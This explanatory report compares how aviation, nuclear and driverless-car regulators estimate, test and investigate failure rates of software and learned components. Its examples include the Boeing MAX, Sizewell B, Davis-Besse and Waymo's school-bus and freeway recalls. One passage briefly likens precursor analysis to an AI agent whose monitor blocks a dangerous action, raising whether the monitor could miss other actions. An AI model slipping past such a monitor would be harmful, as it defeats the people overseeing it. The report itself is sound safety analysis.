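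On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. An internal FAA analysis from early December estimated that, without a correction, the fault would cause about 15 fatal accidents over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The analysis assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the emergency successfully. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. A House of Representatives committee published the analysis in December 2019.

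The estimate of 15 accidents over decades was alarming, but it implied little risk over a few months. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 90,000 hours, 15 accidents would mean one per 29 million hours, a rate about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Only about 300 aircraft were flying between the two crashes. At 250 hours a month each, they flew roughly 330,000 hours, in which the estimate implied about a 1% chance of an accident. Someone who trusted the estimate could reasonably conclude that there was time to prepare the new software.

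The estimate was probably too low, although the second crash could have been one-in-a-hundred bad luck. The assumption about the crews is an obvious possible source of the error. If only half of them had been able to cope, the accident rate would have been fifty times as high and the chance of another crash in those months about 44%. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors when it certifies a design. After the crashes, Congress told the agency to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' expected response times more clearly, and the 2024 circular implements that instruction.

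In both cases the regulators had a probable cause within weeks. EASA could require an earlier version of the software, but MCAS had no safe earlier version, so the FAA's alternative was to ground the fleet for months. The cost of grounding was much easier to see in advance than the weakness of the number used to argue against it. The FAA relied on pilots to interrupt the failure, and while it did, knowing the mechanism could not protect passengers.

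### Why learned components do not fit the process

Developers of a neural network can write a requirement, such as recognising a runway from three miles away, but they cannot trace it to specific code. Training sets the network's weights, and no single weight corresponds to any part of the requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies this lack of traceability as a gap in the current approach.

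Measuring which code the tests exercised does not help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes part to some degree in processing every input, so a single test can achieve complete coverage. Unexercised code in an ordinary program reveals a gap in the tests, but coverage would not reveal that a network has learned to respond to an unusual cloud as if it were a runway.

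### What Europe asks for instead

EASA's main substitute is learning assurance, which applies the idea of development assurance to data and training. EASA (2026) says that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Applicants must therefore describe the conditions in which the system will operate, including abnormal ones, and show that their data represent those conditions. They must test whether the model performs well on new data, withstands disturbed inputs and keeps its performance when transferred to the aircraft's computer. They also need a plan for detecting deterioration in service.

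In one of its objectives, EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. This limit normally holds only if the new data come from the same mix of situations as the training data, so the declared operating conditions matter a great deal. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest guidance, describes these conditions as a stand-in for traceability. It also reports that EASA does not expect anyone to verify every behaviour of a learned system and aims instead to keep the uncertainty within known bounds.

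EASA also wants explanations of a model's behaviour, but it asks for far less than a mechanism for every possible failure. Engineers and investigators should have enough technical information to trace and justify what the model does, and pilots should have what they need to use its output. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the earlier guidance, applicants who cannot fully explain a model's internal logic are expected to add other safeguards. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* reports that EASA added such requirements through a special condition, a rule for a particular novel design, because the existing specifications for small aircraft did not deal adequately with explainability.

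EASA published a first proposal for general rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the European Union's AI Act.

AIN, an aviation news service, reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that a second proposal would follow in 2026. By September of that year, EASA was working on how to apply the framework to individual parts of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

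EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI in June and took comments until 12 August. Earlier issues covered systems that assist people or act under their supervision. The new one adds advanced automation, in which the responsible person may be remote or absent, and techniques such as reinforcement learning. It is guidance for discussion, so its wider scope does not mean that EASA is ready to certify such systems in critical roles. The blog post describes a proposal that a system could qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it demonstrably makes flying safer overall, but never where its failure would be catastrophic.

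### The draft standard and the American approach

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned components, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. They had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The first edition covers only supervised learning and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It sets objectives for the data, the training, the finished model and its installation. It goes no higher than level C, so it does not cover software whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA likewise intends to exclude levels A and B at first, because experience with these systems is limited and accepted methods of assurance are lacking.

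The draft treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. But SAE International and EUROCAE also equate safety in machine learning with meeting agreed performance thresholds, which allow some errors. Learned components therefore reintroduce the measured error rates that DO-178C keeps out of software certification.

Errors per input are hard to translate into failures per flight hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If one misread picture could cause a major failure, the limit of one such failure in 100,000 flight hours would allow one misreading in 3.6 billion pictures. Designers can relax this requirement by making the system act only when several pictures agree, but successive pictures show nearly the same scene, so the network may misread them all.

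The FAA is proceeding case by case. Under the roadmap it issued in 2024, it works within existing rules where it can, begins with uses that pose little risk, and considers only models that no longer change. In an early case, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software had to meet only level D. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, data, training and test results, and the FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax its requirements.

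The FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it wants requirements for measurable properties of the finished network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. This partly answers the old criticism that a good development process does not prove a failure rate, although the resulting estimates still depend on the operating conditions the applicant declares.

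The level C limit is close to the strictest that direct testing can verify. A major failure condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which a fleet or a good simulator could supply. A hazardous condition would require 30 million failure-free hours.

A learned component could still contribute to a more critical function if a conventional system protected against its errors. The industry's guidelines for aircraft systems allow one of two independent components to be developed to level C if the other is developed to level A. The manufacturer would then have to show that the two are independent, and most of the evidence for safety would have to come from the conventional component.

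## How nuclear power sets, tests and investigates failure probabilities

Unlike aviation regulators, who assign no failure rate to software, nuclear regulators accept one but limit how low it may be. American rules also require plant owners to find the cause of every significant failure. Both practices are based on probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to calculate how often the whole plant would have an accident.

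### From an initiating event to core damage

Analysts most want to predict core damage, an accident in which the nuclear fuel overheats and may melt. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it needs cooling for days. Analysts list the initiating events that could threaten this cooling, such as a broken pipe, a fire or the loss of the electricity grid, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system according to whether it works.

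An imaginary plant loses grid power three times a century, or 0.03 times a year. Two diesel generators then have to power the cooling pumps. Engineers calculate the probability that these fail using fault trees, a method also used for aircraft. In this example, a generator fails to start on 0.5% of demands, stops while running on 1.2%, and fails to connect on 0.3%. Any one of these faults leaves the pumps without that generator's power, so each generator fails on about 2% of demands. If the generators fail independently, both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

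A steam-driven pump can then cool the reactor until its batteries run out. The pump works 95% of the time, and in 90% of those cases power returns before the batteries run out. If the pump fails, power returns soon enough only half the time.

| After the loss of the grid | Result | Times per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | Fuel stays cool | 29,988 |
| Both fail, pump works, power returns in time | Fuel stays cool | 10.26 |
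| Both fail, pump works, batteries run out first | Core damage | 1.14 |
| Both fail, pump fails, power returns quickly | Fuel stays cool | 0.30 |
| Both fail, pump fails, power does not return quickly | Core damage | 0.30 |

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The third row comes from multiplying along the branches:

0.03 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.00000114

The two core damage rows add up to 1.44 per million reactor-years. A real assessment adds up thousands of such sequences to get the plant's core damage frequency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses one in 10,000 reactor-years as its benchmark. The group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency on safety recommended the same figure for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. With roughly 400 reactors in the world, a frequency of one in 10,000 would mean a core damage accident about every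 25 years.

### The beta factor

The two generators in the example may share a fuel supply, a design and a maintenance crew. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its twin. If each generator fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is

((1 − β) · q)² + β · q

The first term covers two separate failures and the second covers shared causes. With q = 0.02 and β = 0.05, this gives

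0.000361 + 0.001 = 0.001361

If generators failed independently, grid loss would lead to core damage 1.44 times per million reactor-years. Shared causes raise that frequency to 4.9, which is 3.4 times as high, and account for 73% of the new total, although only one generator failure in twenty has a shared cause.

Adding a third generator would make a total failure fifty times rarer if all three were independent. But if any shared cause would disable all three, the third generator only lowers the probability from 0.00136 to 0.00101. Using better generators to cut q to 0.002 makes separate double failures a hundred times rarer but shared ones only ten times rarer, so shared causes then account for about 97% of the total. Double failures are rare, so analysts have to estimate β from the records of many plants, which may differ from the one they are assessing.

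A shared cause can disable even the system that shuts a reactor down, as happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. Opening either of two breakers would have cut the power that holds up the control rods, but poor maintenance had left the same part sticking in both. Neither opened when it should have, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Investigators then discovered that both breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down manually at almost the same moment.

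Identical copies of a program have a beta factor close to 1 for software faults. When failures are rare, the correlation Chen measured between different language models' errors also acts like a beta factor.

### How the estimates compare with the accidents

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) of 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that designers had concentrated on. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979.

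Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so the study's estimate implied about a 2.5% chance of a core melt over that period. The accident made a higher rate more plausible, though a single accident cannot refute the estimate. The study did better at identifying the kind of accident to expect, since this one combined a small leak with operator error.

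Nearly the same accident had begun 18 months earlier, in September 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the open valve after about twenty minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer understood the mechanism and warned colleagues in writing that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

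Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The major core damage accidents in that time were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi (2011). This count excludes several smaller fuel-melting accidents, mostly in early designs. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about one per 6,700 reactor-years. A true rate of one per 10,000 would produce two accidents on average, so three is unsurprising. If the true rate were one per 100,000, the chance of three or more would be about 0.1%. This comparison combines very different reactors, and newer ones may be much safer.

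The count also depends on whether Fukushima, where a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors, is counted as one event or three. Counting reactors instead of accidents gives one in 4,000. Risk assessments of the time usually considered one reactor at a time and often left out floods, but the tsunami left only one of the site's emergency diesel generators supplying power.

### Defence in depth

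A risk assessment can include only the causes that somebody has listed. Nuclear regulators therefore require defence in depth, several layers of protection that are each meant to work if the earlier ones fail. The layers are measures to prevent disturbances, controls that correct them, safety systems that shut down and cool the reactor, a strong containment building, and plans to protect people nearby. At Three Mile Island, operators defeated the cooling system in a way its designers had not expected, but the containment kept in nearly all the dangerous material.

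This is why regulators do not accept a low calculated failure probability in place of a layer of protection. If a plant's owner calculated that core damage would occur once in ten million years and proposed to leave out the containment, public safety would depend on the calculation having missed nothing. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, operating experience led the agency to add requirements for a total loss of alternating current and for failures of automatic shutdown, which the plants' original safety analyses had not covered.

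The calculations are still valuable because engineers cannot tell from the layers alone which weakness to repair first or when another pump would barely improve safety. Under the proposed rule, owners could use a calculated change in core damage frequency to show that a modification needs no prior approval, but they would also have to preserve defence in depth and safety margins. The NRC writes that risk assessment "would not replace or supplant the deterministic licensing basis", meaning the requirements a plant must meet for specified accidents.

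Another part of the proposal relies more heavily on estimated frequencies. Draft guidance would sort initiating events by frequency, require less demanding analysis of the rarer ones, and could drop some altogether as not credible. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package removes "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). Reducing the analysis may be justified where the data are good, but it would make errors in an event's estimated frequency matter more, because an error could remove the event from the safety analysis as well as distort the total risk estimate.

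### What Sizewell B could claim for its software

Sizewell B, the British power station with a complex computer system and a simple hard-wired backup, shows how regulators apply these ideas to software. In Hansard (1989), a minister explained that the computer-based system would protect against all faults and the hard-wired one against "the less unlikely faults". Each system has four channels, and any two can trigger a shutdown. That protects the plant against broken hardware, but not against a mistake in software that all the channels share.

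The original requirement was that the computer system should fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, reports that people doubted whether anyone could demonstrate this. A new analysis of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough. Two invented faults show how a plant can tolerate the weaker figure. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and only the computer system protects against it, the fault goes unprotected once in ten million years:

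(1/10,000) × (1/1,000) = 1/10,000,000

If the computer system were the only protection, a fault that occurs every year would go unprotected once in 1,000 years, which is far too often. If a backup also fails on only one in 1,000 of the demands that the computer system misses, the interval becomes a million years. The backup can remain simple because it only has to deal with the more frequent faults.

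*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the evidence for the software. Engineers examined the development process, tested the program intensively, and analysed its code with a tool called MALPAS. The analysis was the largest of its type ever attempted, but it could not handle some of the most complex code. The tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so they could not directly support a claim about failure probability. Experts weighed all this evidence informally and agreed that it justified claiming a failure probability of one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000.

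The requirement was relaxed after the evidence had fallen short, but the original figure was stricter than the plant needed, and the assessors did not overstate their evidence. The regulator also had the power to refuse. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records the government's assurance that inspectors would not let the software operate until the owner had made an acceptable safety case.

After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of the protection software. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence takes 46,000 failure-free demands, and Littlewood writes that they ran such a test for Sizewell. A claim at this level is therefore practical to test, unlike aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours.

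The limits that regulators set today are close to what such testing can support. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a strong justification, the owner may claim only that the system fails on fewer than about three demands in ten, which is hardly any protection. Owners also cannot reach a low figure by multiplying the failure probabilities of several weak systems. If a plant relies on a group of low-grade computer systems in the same accident sequence, the group should get credit for at most about a tenfold reduction in risk.

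To claim more, the owner must show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent specialists have searched the finished system for faults. ONR also highly recommends statistical testing, but it bases its judgement mainly on the design and how the developers produced it. If the independent search finds many faults, inspectors question the whole production process.

For the most important safety functions, ONR expects at least one of the diverse systems to work without a computer. ONR records that British assessors told the designers of the EPR, a French reactor, to show that its new non-computerised system was truly different from the computer-based ones. They also asked the designers to justify the systems' reliability figures, both separately and in combination. In a later assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, ONR recorded that the company seeking approval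 had found significant shortfalls in how the developers had produced the main computer platform, and had planned work to address them. The assessor accepted that the hardware-based backup was diverse enough.

### The duty to find the cause

American law comes closest to settling whether a lower failure rate is enough when nobody knows the cause. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, dating from 1970, sets out 18 quality assurance criteria for nuclear plants. According to the text in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, Criterion XVI, on corrective action, requires owners to ensure that failures, defects and similar problems are "promptly identified and corrected". For significant problems, they must also ensure that "the cause of the condition is determined and corrective action taken to preclude ...".

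Criterion XVI does not specify a failure rate, so an owner who replaced a failed safety valve with one that failed a tenth as often would not comply merely by showing the improvement. Minor problems only need to be corrected, which keeps the duty manageable, since a large plant records thousands of them.

The regulation doesn't specify how deep the explanation has to go. An engineer investigating a corroded valve could stop at the acid that attacked it, at the leak that supplied the acid, or at the inspection programme that missed the leak. The rule's purpose suggests that the explanation must go deep enough for the resulting action to prevent a repetition, so an AI developer would not need to account for every weight in a model. The lack of tasks with software tools in the safety training might count as a cause if adding them stopped the failure, but a report that more training had made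 the failure thirty times rarer would not identify a cause.

The NRC still enforces Criterion XVI, which was among the requirements inspectors cited when they issued eight findings against suppliers in the period covered by *The Vendor Times* (NRC, 2025). The package proposed in July 2026 includes an optional alternative to Appendix B, called Appendix T, for new plants that copy one already built and operated. Appendix T is meant to be more flexible, but corrective action would still have to include preventing recurrence. An executive order had set late November 2026 as the deadline for final rules. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order.

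### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the Davis-Besse reactor found a large cavity beside it. Boric acid from leaking coolant had corroded through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold pressure, to contain water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

Staff had been correcting the symptoms for years. Acid deposits built up on the reactor head, and crews cleaned off only part of them during refuelling. From 1999, rust-coloured particles clogged the filters of the radiation monitors, so staff changed the filters far more often. They also repeatedly washed acid off the air coolers. Staff blamed the joints above the reactor head, which had a history of leaking. Each correction worked for a while, but none affected the corrosion.

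Criterion XVI was in force throughout, which shows that a legal duty to find the cause does not ensure that anyone finds it. A wrong explanation can be worse than none if it stops people from looking further. The staff's explanation was plausible and had been true of earlier leaks, which made the new evidence easy to dismiss.

In 2001 the NRC asked plants with vulnerable nozzles to inspect them by the end of the year. It prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but then let the owner keep the plant running until mid-February 2002, partly because of a risk estimate. The estimate covered the risk of a cracked nozzle breaking off, but not corrosion of the reactor head, which was the more advanced danger. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the quality of the estimate in 2004. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest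 up to then, for violations that included failing to correct known problems.

### Learning from accident precursors

Core damage is too rare to measure directly at one plant or even in one country, but partial failures are much more common. On the Lewis group's advice, the NRC started a programme in 1979 to analyse these accident precursors. Analysts take a real event, set the equipment that failed to "failed" in the plant's risk model, and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

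Suppose the imaginary plant loses the grid and one generator fails. If the other generator also fails, the event tree gives a 12% chance of core damage. The risk of core damage therefore depends on how likely the second failure is, which depends on why the first generator failed.

| What is known about the first failure | Chance that the second generator also fails | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
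| The cause affected only that generator | 2% | 0.24% |
| The cause is unknown | 6.8% | 0.82% |
| Both generators had the same contaminated fuel | nearly 100% | about 12% |

The observed event is the same in all three rows, but the risk differs by a factor of fifty. An investigation can therefore change the estimate far more than additional years of operation without a failure. The same calculation would work for an AI agent whose monitor blocks a dangerous action, if the developer knew whether the monitor could miss other actions with the same cause.

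The programme's first study, published in 1982, used precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of 2 to 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, dozens of times the WASH-1400 estimate. The nuclear industry disputed the result, which depended heavily on a few events, including Three Mile Island. Analysts later calculated that the condition of the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 had added about six in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over a year. The NRC's reports up to the early 2020s list no significant precursor since then.

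Precursor analysis gives warning before a disaster, but only if someone recognises the event. The corrosion at Davis-Besse had been advancing for years before anyone recorded it, and people recorded the first Salem failure only because of the second.

### Learned components in safety functions

Nuclear regulators have so far extended their existing software rules to learned systems. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) sets out the common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, including Britain, Canada, China, Germany and South Korea. The new edition states that its positions "remain applicable" to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attends the task force's meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference, but does not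 endorse it for regulatory use.

The common position requires owners to provide evidence about the finished product, how developers actually produced it, and the competence of the people involved, so a good test result is not enough. Owners must also agree with the regulator at the start on what evidence they will provide. The document's definition of software includes all data that determine a system's calculations, which would cover the weights of a neural network. A developer therefore could not avoid the requirements by arguing that the program that runs the network is short and simple.

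It is unclear how a learned system could satisfy the old rules. A network's weights do not correspond to written requirements, as aviation regulators have also found, so independent specialists cannot check it line by line. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear uses that grade each use by the consequences of a failure and by how much the system does without a person. In the United States, the proposed Appendix T would require owners to control software with a safety function throughout its life, so it would also cover changes made by retraining.

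In Britain, the owner of a learned protection system could not claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, however well the system had performed in tests. The same limit applies to any other computer-based system. The owner would first have to justify claiming anything better than three failures in ten demands. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts that advances in software engineering could one day support a figure lower than one in 10,000, and its guide is due for review in December 2026.

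## What deployed learned systems have shown after fixes

Regulators still keep learned systems out of the most critical functions in aviation and nuclear power, so the best evidence on how such systems behave in dangerous work comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. US law requires the company to report safety defects, and police officers, schools and bystanders with phones see mistakes that its engineers might miss. Several of these failures happened again after Waymo had corrected them.

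### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a stopped bus. It halted, then drove round the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts that a local television station broadcast a video that month of a Waymo car driving round a school bus.

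The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had very likely been other such incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

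Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the regulator of a defect. Its software had long included a feature that moves a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July, but those miles provided no evidence about the fault because they were driven before the update introduced it.

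Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a correction on every affected car, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. The recall required no further work because the cars already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 police citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

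Waymo said its corrective updates in November had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents of cars passing school buses, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the incidents had continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, has published preliminary findings on one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

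On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person the car can contact for advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

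This failure had a different cause from the one described in the recall. The software had stopped the car but had low confidence in its reading of the scene, and a person gave it the wrong answer. It had not misclassified itself as an obstacle. Even a perfect fix by Waymo for the August fault could not have prevented this failure. The two failures look the same from the pavement, though, and a count of buses passed includes both.

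NHTSA took the matter up again on 6 November 2026, when it opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a website about AI failures, quotes the filing. In it, NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for finishing installation of the correction. A query is a request for information, not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

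### What the school bus counts can show

The remedy could have worked even if most incidents came after it, because the cars may have driven many more miles after it than before. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, which is 18 million miles at two million miles a week. If NHTSA counted incidents until the end of the school year in May 2026, the later period lasted about 27 weeks. The fleet was growing, and at an average of three million miles a week it would have driven 81 million miles in that period. If the remedy had changed nothing, about 82% of the incidents would then fall in the later period. If the share was 60%, the rate per mile had dropped by two-thirds.

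But if NHTSA stopped counting in late January, the two periods were about equally long, and a share of 60% would mean that the rate had risen by half. "A majority" is therefore consistent with the fix working well or failing completely. NHTSA marks the totals as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which.

Waymo's reply allows a better calculation. The 12 citations in the recall report came within about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. Excluding the summer holidays, there were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. At the old rate, Waymo would have received about 34 citations in that time. If it received none, the rule of three puts the new rate below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, which is less than a tenth of the old one. That is good evidence of improvement, provided Waymo's statement is complete and police have ticketed its cars as consistently as before. Much of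 the improvement would be due to whatever Waymo changed after November 2025, since the violations continued into the new year.

Citations also miss failures. In the earliest event in Waymo's chronology, a car slowed to five miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. It brought no citation, and the company found it only through its monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's summary lists only eight citations from Austin, where the district documented 19 violations. Austin's figures are relatively complete because cameras on its buses film passing vehicles, and a district without such cameras might record nothing.

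The most useful missing number is how often the cars stopped correctly for school buses. Twenty failures in 1,000 encounters would be a rate of 2%, and twenty in 100,000 would be 0.02%. The lower rate might be far better than human drivers' rate, judging by the five who passed the bus in Austin, but one street on one morning is too small a sample for a reliable comparison. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report includes neither those rates nor Waymo's own.

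Waymo also does not disclose in that report whether it retrained a network, changed a written rule, or did both, so the case is not a clean test of how far training can reduce failures. Waymo's engineers had found and removed one cause, but cars still passed buses for at least one other reason.

Waymo could separate the effect of the fix from everything else that changed by running a controlled experiment, leaving the old software on randomly chosen cars and comparing them with the rest. Nobody would accept this for a fault that endangers children. The gradual installation in November put old and new software on the road together, but only for 12 days. At the earlier citation rate, the entire fleet would have received about three citations in that time, far too few for a comparison.

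### Entering closed freeway lanes

A similar sequence followed in 2026 on freeways, which Waymo had opened to its driverless service the year before. According to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped freeway service again, decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

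On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" to the public, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions, but it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. California acted because of the harm the fault could cause if it happened again, as Europe's aviation regulator had done after the JetBlue upset.

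Two more recalls followed within days, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns places where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet, and reports that cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes when it filed the recall, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record).

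The 13 events listed before the June recall happened on three days. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so these events are closer to three independent failures than to 13. Those three days fell within less than six weeks in spring, whereas 19 weeks passed between the return to freeways on 25 June and the incursion on 5 November. The remedy may well have made the failure rarer, but Waymo has restricted its freeway driving repeatedly, and nobody can calculate failure rates without the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

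The company also may not have understood the May incidents well. Its report attributes them to cars giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first fault requires a change in the car's priorities, and the second requires better perception. The June update addressed both and also made cars slow down where they might be in a construction zone, which is a sensible precaution when the cause is uncertain.

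In June, before the November incursions, Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counted the construction zones, after flooded roads and school buses, as the third problem where Waymo made a quick correction, kept driving, and then had further incidents. Koopman already suspected that end-to-end learning makes retraining unreliable, and he asks whether it is the reason for these failures and why anyone should trust the next quick correction. The questions are fair, but his three cases cannot show how often Waymo's corrections fail. Three failures in five corrections would be alarming, unlike three in several hundred, and the total is hard to count because a correction that works produces no recall or news story.

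### The overall crash record

Although these failures kept returning, Waymo's cars injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. The analysis compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, regardless of fault. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the differences as numbers of crashes. Dividing each difference by the percentage reduction gives roughly the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

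| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

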